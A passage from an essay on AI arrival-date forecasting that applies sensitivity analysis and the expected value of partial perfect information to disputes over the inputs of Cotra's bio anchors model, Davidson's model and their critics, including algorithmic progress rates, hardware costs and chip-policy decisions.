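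A more awkward problem is that the forecasts can be very skewed, and Puy and colleagues caution that variance can be a poor measure of uncertainty in such cases. In Lifland's December 2025 forecast, the 10% date was five years before the median and the 90% date was more than 50 years after it, so a few very late runs could dominate the variance. If AI never arrives in some runs, the variance is undefined.

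Forecasters can avoid this by asking whether AI arrives before a given year, which turns each result into a yes or a no. This may change how the inputs rank. In the example with equal chances for both training dates, the training date has more than twice the first-order index of the runtime date. But if the question is whether AI arrives by 2032, both have a first-order index of 33% and a total effect of 67%, because AI arrives that early only if both dates are 2030.

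## Which empirical disputes are worth settling

Whether a dispute is worth settling depends on how uncertain the input is, how strongly it affects the model's arrival date, how far research could narrow that uncertainty, and whether any decision depends on the date. An input that dominates the arrival date can still be a poor subject for research if nobody can measure it or no plan depends on the answer.

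### The value of learning an input

Health economists use a standard formula to decide which uncertainties deserve further study. The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) of an input X is:

EVPPI(X) = E_X[max_a E(U | X)] − max_a E(U)

Here a is the action chosen and U is the value of its outcome. The last term is the expected value of the best action given present knowledge. The term before it is the expected value when the decision-maker learns X before choosing the best action, averaged over all the values X might take. *Calculating Partial Expected Value of Perfect Information in Cost-Effectiveness Models* (Brennan, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2007) describes this calculation as two nested expectations. *Expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI)* (YHEC, 2016), a health-economics glossary entry, defines EVPPI as the most a decision-maker should pay for perfect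 information about the input. A real study is worth less because it leaves some uncertainty.

In the simplest case, the action is to name a date and the penalty is the square of the error. The best choice is then the mean, the expected penalty is the variance, and learning X is worth the variance it removes. Suppose one input contributes a standard deviation of 0.3 years, another contributes 3 years and everything else contributes 5 years, all independently.

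| Input settled | Variance left | Share removed | Standard deviation left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.09 | – | 5.84 years |
| The 0.3-year input | 34.00 | 0.3% | 5.83 years |
| The 3-year input | 25.09 | 26% | 5.01 years |

Reducing the uncertainty in the larger input is worth far more than eliminating it in the smaller one. Just halving the larger input's standard deviation would remove 20% of the variance.

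The values change when someone has a real decision to make. Suppose the mean arrival date in this example is 2035 and the errors follow a normal distribution, which gives a 20% chance of arrival before 2030. A government can either spend $1 billion on preparations now or wait and suffer a loss if AI arrives before 2030.

| Loss if unprepared | Value of learning the 0.3-year input | Value of learning the 3-year input |
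|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | A few thousand dollars | $160 million |
| $5.1 billion | $29 million | $300 million |

If the loss is $4 billion, waiting is clearly cheaper on average, and settling the smaller input almost never changes that. At $5.1 billion, the two options cost nearly the same, so even a small shift in the date can change the choice. Settling the smaller input is then worth about a tenth as much as settling the larger one, although it removes only a hundredth as much variance.

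### Why the 2050s forecast looks too late

We can test these ideas on the dispute over Cotra's 2020 forecast, which has had time to develop. Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so nobody knows yet how wrong her date was. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares her date with current forecasts, which he puts mostly between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Her growth rates are easier to check, and Alexander relies on a 2025 analysis by John Crox that compares them with Epoch AI's data.

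Applying the arrival-date formula to a gap of 13 orders of magnitude (OOM) in 2020 shows roughly how much each error mattered:

| Growth rates | Yearly growth of effective compute | Arrival date |
|---|---|---|
| As Cotra and Davidson assumed | 3.6-fold | 2043 |
| Physical compute corrected | 4.7-fold | 2039 |
| Algorithms corrected | 8.3-fold | 2034 |
| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 2033 |

Correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone moves the forecast nearly all the way to the fully corrected date, which supports Alexander's view that this error caused most of the forecast's inaccuracy. The smaller error in physical compute arose partly because Cotra and Davidson left out the length of training runs, which developers have been increasing.

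Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019. They found that the newest needed about 44 times less computation to match the performance of the oldest, which means the computation required halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for transformative AI.

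According to Alexander, later research found that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks, and image classification was an easy one. Hernandez and Brown's rate is 0.23 OOM a year, compared with about 0.11 in Cotra's forecast and 0.48 in Epoch's data. Cotra's adjustment accounts for a little under a third of the error, and her choice of source accounts for the rest.

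Alexander's conclusion doesn't hold in Cotra's own spreadsheet, because she caps the savings from algorithms at 3 OOM for the medium-horizon anchor. Algorithms reach that cap in 2040 at her halving time of two years, and in 2026 if they improve threefold a year. In 2040, developers in her model can still afford only about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, a tenth of what the anchor requires even after the savings, so correcting the rate alone would not change that anchor's median date. By 2052, the median for the whole model, every anchor except evolution has reached its cap even at her slower rate.

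This complicates Alexander's suggestion that a formal sensitivity analysis would have identified algorithmic progress as crucial. An analysis of the median could have missed it unless it also varied the caps. An analysis of the chance of arrival by 2030 or 2036 would have been more likely to identify it.

### How much the requirement mattered

Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives an arrival date of 2030 with Epoch's numbers, and thinks the choice of anchors hardly mattered. A 2025 update of Davidson's model changed the growth rates and the training requirement separately, and the results suggest that the requirement mattered at least as much:

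| Training requirement | Original growth rates | Growth rates based on Epoch's data |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 2040 | Late 2034 |
| 2 × 10³² FLOP | 2032 | Late 2028 |

Lowering the requirement brings arrival forward by eight years at the original growth rates and by about six at the faster ones. Faster growth alone brings it forward by a little over five years.

The update bases the new requirement on an estimate of what AI could already do. It assumes that AI systems of late 2024, trained with about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, and that getting from 1% to 100% takes another 6 OOM. The 2.5% is a judgment informed by METR's tests and interviews with researchers. If the true figure were 1%, the requirement would be only about 2.5 times higher, but the update's author accepts that a figure such as 0.25% or 15% would move the date substantially.

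This is compatible with a narrow reading of Alexander's claim about the anchors. Removing the outer anchors leaves the median requirement roughly where it was, but replacing the anchors with an estimate almost four orders of magnitude lower changes it.

Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022) reached an early date by yet another route. He kept Cotra's framework and changed its inputs:

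| Input | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn's best guess |
|---|---|---|
| Halving time of the requirement through better algorithms | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years |
| Halving time of the price of compute | 2.5 years | 2.8 years |
| Computation the AI uses, compared with a brain | 10 times as much | About a third as much |
| Weight on the lifetime and short-horizon anchors | 25% | 34% |
| Weight on the genome and evolution anchors | 20% | 4% |
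| Median date | 2052 | 2036 |

He thought the AI could be smaller because people learn inefficiently. A person sees little data and can't learn in parallel, so the brain may have to be larger than an equally capable network.

Hobbhahn changed everything at once, but the earlier approximations for the anchors give an idea of each change's effect. Assuming a smaller AI lowers the median requirement by about 2.4 OOM, and the new weights lower it by about 0.8. For the medium-horizon anchor, faster algorithmic progress lowers the requirement by a further 0.9 OOM by 2036, ignoring the cap. So most of the shift seems to come from the comparison with the brain, although Hobbhahn also correctly predicted that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected.

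Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, raised the chance of transformative AI by 2036 to 35%, from 18% in her original best guess. According to a summary of the update, she had three main reasons. Two concern how much compute is required, namely a lower bar for what counts as transformative and the possibility that training on short tasks is enough. The third was surprisingly fast progress in the field.

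The evidence is better for the growth rates than for any of these requirements. Epoch's data contradict Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, but no measurement yet shows whether the true requirement is 10³² or 10³⁶ FLOP. If a corrected model gives an early date, the forecaster may have found the right requirement, or several wrong inputs may happen to produce a plausible date.

### What the critics had argued about

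Much of the criticism concerned hardware. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* put an 80% chance on her hardware milestones being too optimistic. Hobbhahn also expected slower hardware progress, his only disagreement that implied a later date. He later withdrew this objection because he had relied on chips' speed with 32-bit numbers.

If the price of compute had halved every 3.5 years instead of every 2.5, developers would have had about 0.2 OOM less compute for the same money after six years. The error in the estimate of algorithmic progress was about 2.2 OOM over the same period. On the evidence so far, the critics who expected slower hardware progress were wrong, and even if they had been right, a near-term arrival date would have changed little.

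Nostalgebraist, a blogger, objected that Cotra's model was mostly an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law (the long-running growth in computing power) would continue. Alexander thinks this objection is misplaced because AI now seems likely to arrive before hardware progress stalls. But hardware matters a lot to the model's forecast for the whole century. In figures quoted in the debate, the chance of transformative AI this century is 34% with no improvement in hardware and 78% with a very large improvement, which is close to Cotra's figure for 2100. The dispute over hardware is therefore more important to readers interested in 2100 than to those interested in 2030.

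Nostalgebraist also noted, almost in passing, how little research lay behind the forecast for algorithms. This was probably the most useful criticism of the growth inputs. Critics tend to argue about inputs they disagree with, so they can overlook a poorly researched number that nobody has a strong opinion about.

Yudkowsky's broader objection was that a new approach would overtake the old one. In *Biological Anchors*, an earlier essay, Alexander says Yudkowsky gave even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* describes much of the critique as a comparison with earlier failed forecasts of the same type. He thought this comparison did little to undermine the report.

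People still disagree about whether the new approach has arrived. Since 2024, developers have improved AI partly by letting it reason for longer before answering. Alexander considers this a real change but too small to explain Cotra's error, since her calculation spans many orders of magnitude. One of his critics estimates that GPT-5 used less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas earlier generations each used about a hundred times more than the last. The critic thinks that longer reasoning explains much of the recent progress and that Yudkowsky was right. A commenter replied that longer reasoning soon costs more than hiring people. If the critic is right, Cotra's model left out an important input.

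The rate of algorithmic progress is still unsettled. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates the total gain from individual improvements to language models, but several entries are rough allowances for techniques that nobody has measured properly. A separate analysis of small language models puts progress at about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size fixed, compared with Epoch's threefold.

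With 6 orders of magnitude left and physical compute growing 3.6-fold a year, the lower rate of algorithmic progress delays arrival from 5.8 years away to 7.9. The two rates don't measure quite the same thing, since the lower one excludes better data and any gains that appear only in larger models. Researchers could narrow the difference by training old and new algorithms on the same data at several model sizes. That makes this dispute a better candidate for research than the one between Cotra and the superforecasters over how fast the price of compute halves, which shifted arrival by about four months under similar conditions.

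### Whether to drop a dispute that barely moves the date

Such a dispute is worth dropping mainly because research time is limited. Cotra spent most of hers on the training requirement. With a few more weeks on algorithms, she might have questioned a forecast based mainly on image classifiers. In METR's simplified model, settling labour's share of AI research would move the arrival date by less than three months. The pace of automation and diminishing returns each move it by years, so someone interested only in the date should study those instead.

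But few people need only the arrival date. Substitution between tasks, for example, affects the date much less than it affects the length of takeoff, which is the main subject of Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy. A labour ministry planning retraining programmes might reasonably care more about how long takeoff lasts than about whether it begins in 2031 or 2033.

Chip policy is another example. Suppose an export restriction cuts a company's computing power tenfold while its research staff stays the same. Under the Cobb–Douglas function in METR's model, research input falls to 13% of its former level if labour's share is 0.12, and to 22% if it is 0.35. The restriction slows research far more in the first case, although the same disagreement about labour's share hardly moves Kwa's date. With labour's share at the midpoint of Kwa's range, research input falls to 10% if labour and compute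 are perfect complements, and to 24% if their elasticity of substitution is 2.58. A government considering such a restriction has good reason to pay for better estimates of labour's share and the elasticity.

An input can also affect the chance of a very early date while barely moving the median. Cotra, for example, removed the lowest training requirements from her distributions. Hobbhahn thought she had removed too much, because a system only somewhat larger than those of 2022 might be transformative. After weighting, the removal took about 3.5 percentage points from the lifetime and short-horizon anchors.

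In the illustrative mixture, putting those points back would bring the median forward by only about two months, but it could raise the chance of arrival by 2030 by up to 3.5 percentage points, from the 8% that Cotra's inputs gave. Not all of those points should be put back, because developers had already trained systems above some of those requirements without transforming the economy. Still, this dispute matters more to anyone preparing for an early arrival than its effect on the median suggests.

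A minor input's share of the variance grows as researchers settle the larger ones. In the worked example, the 0.3-year input accounts for 0.3% of the variance. If research reduced the standard deviation from everything else to one year, its share would rise to 8%. It would still move the date by only a few months, so the larger share alone is a weak reason to study it. There is a stronger reason if the model changes so that the input moves the date further, as happened with current coding uplift when AI Futures Project began forecasting from uplift directly.

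Forecasters can stop researching a minor input without settling on a single value for it. If they keep its full range in the model, they can check again whether it matters whenever the other inputs or the decision changes, which takes far less work than resolving the dispute.
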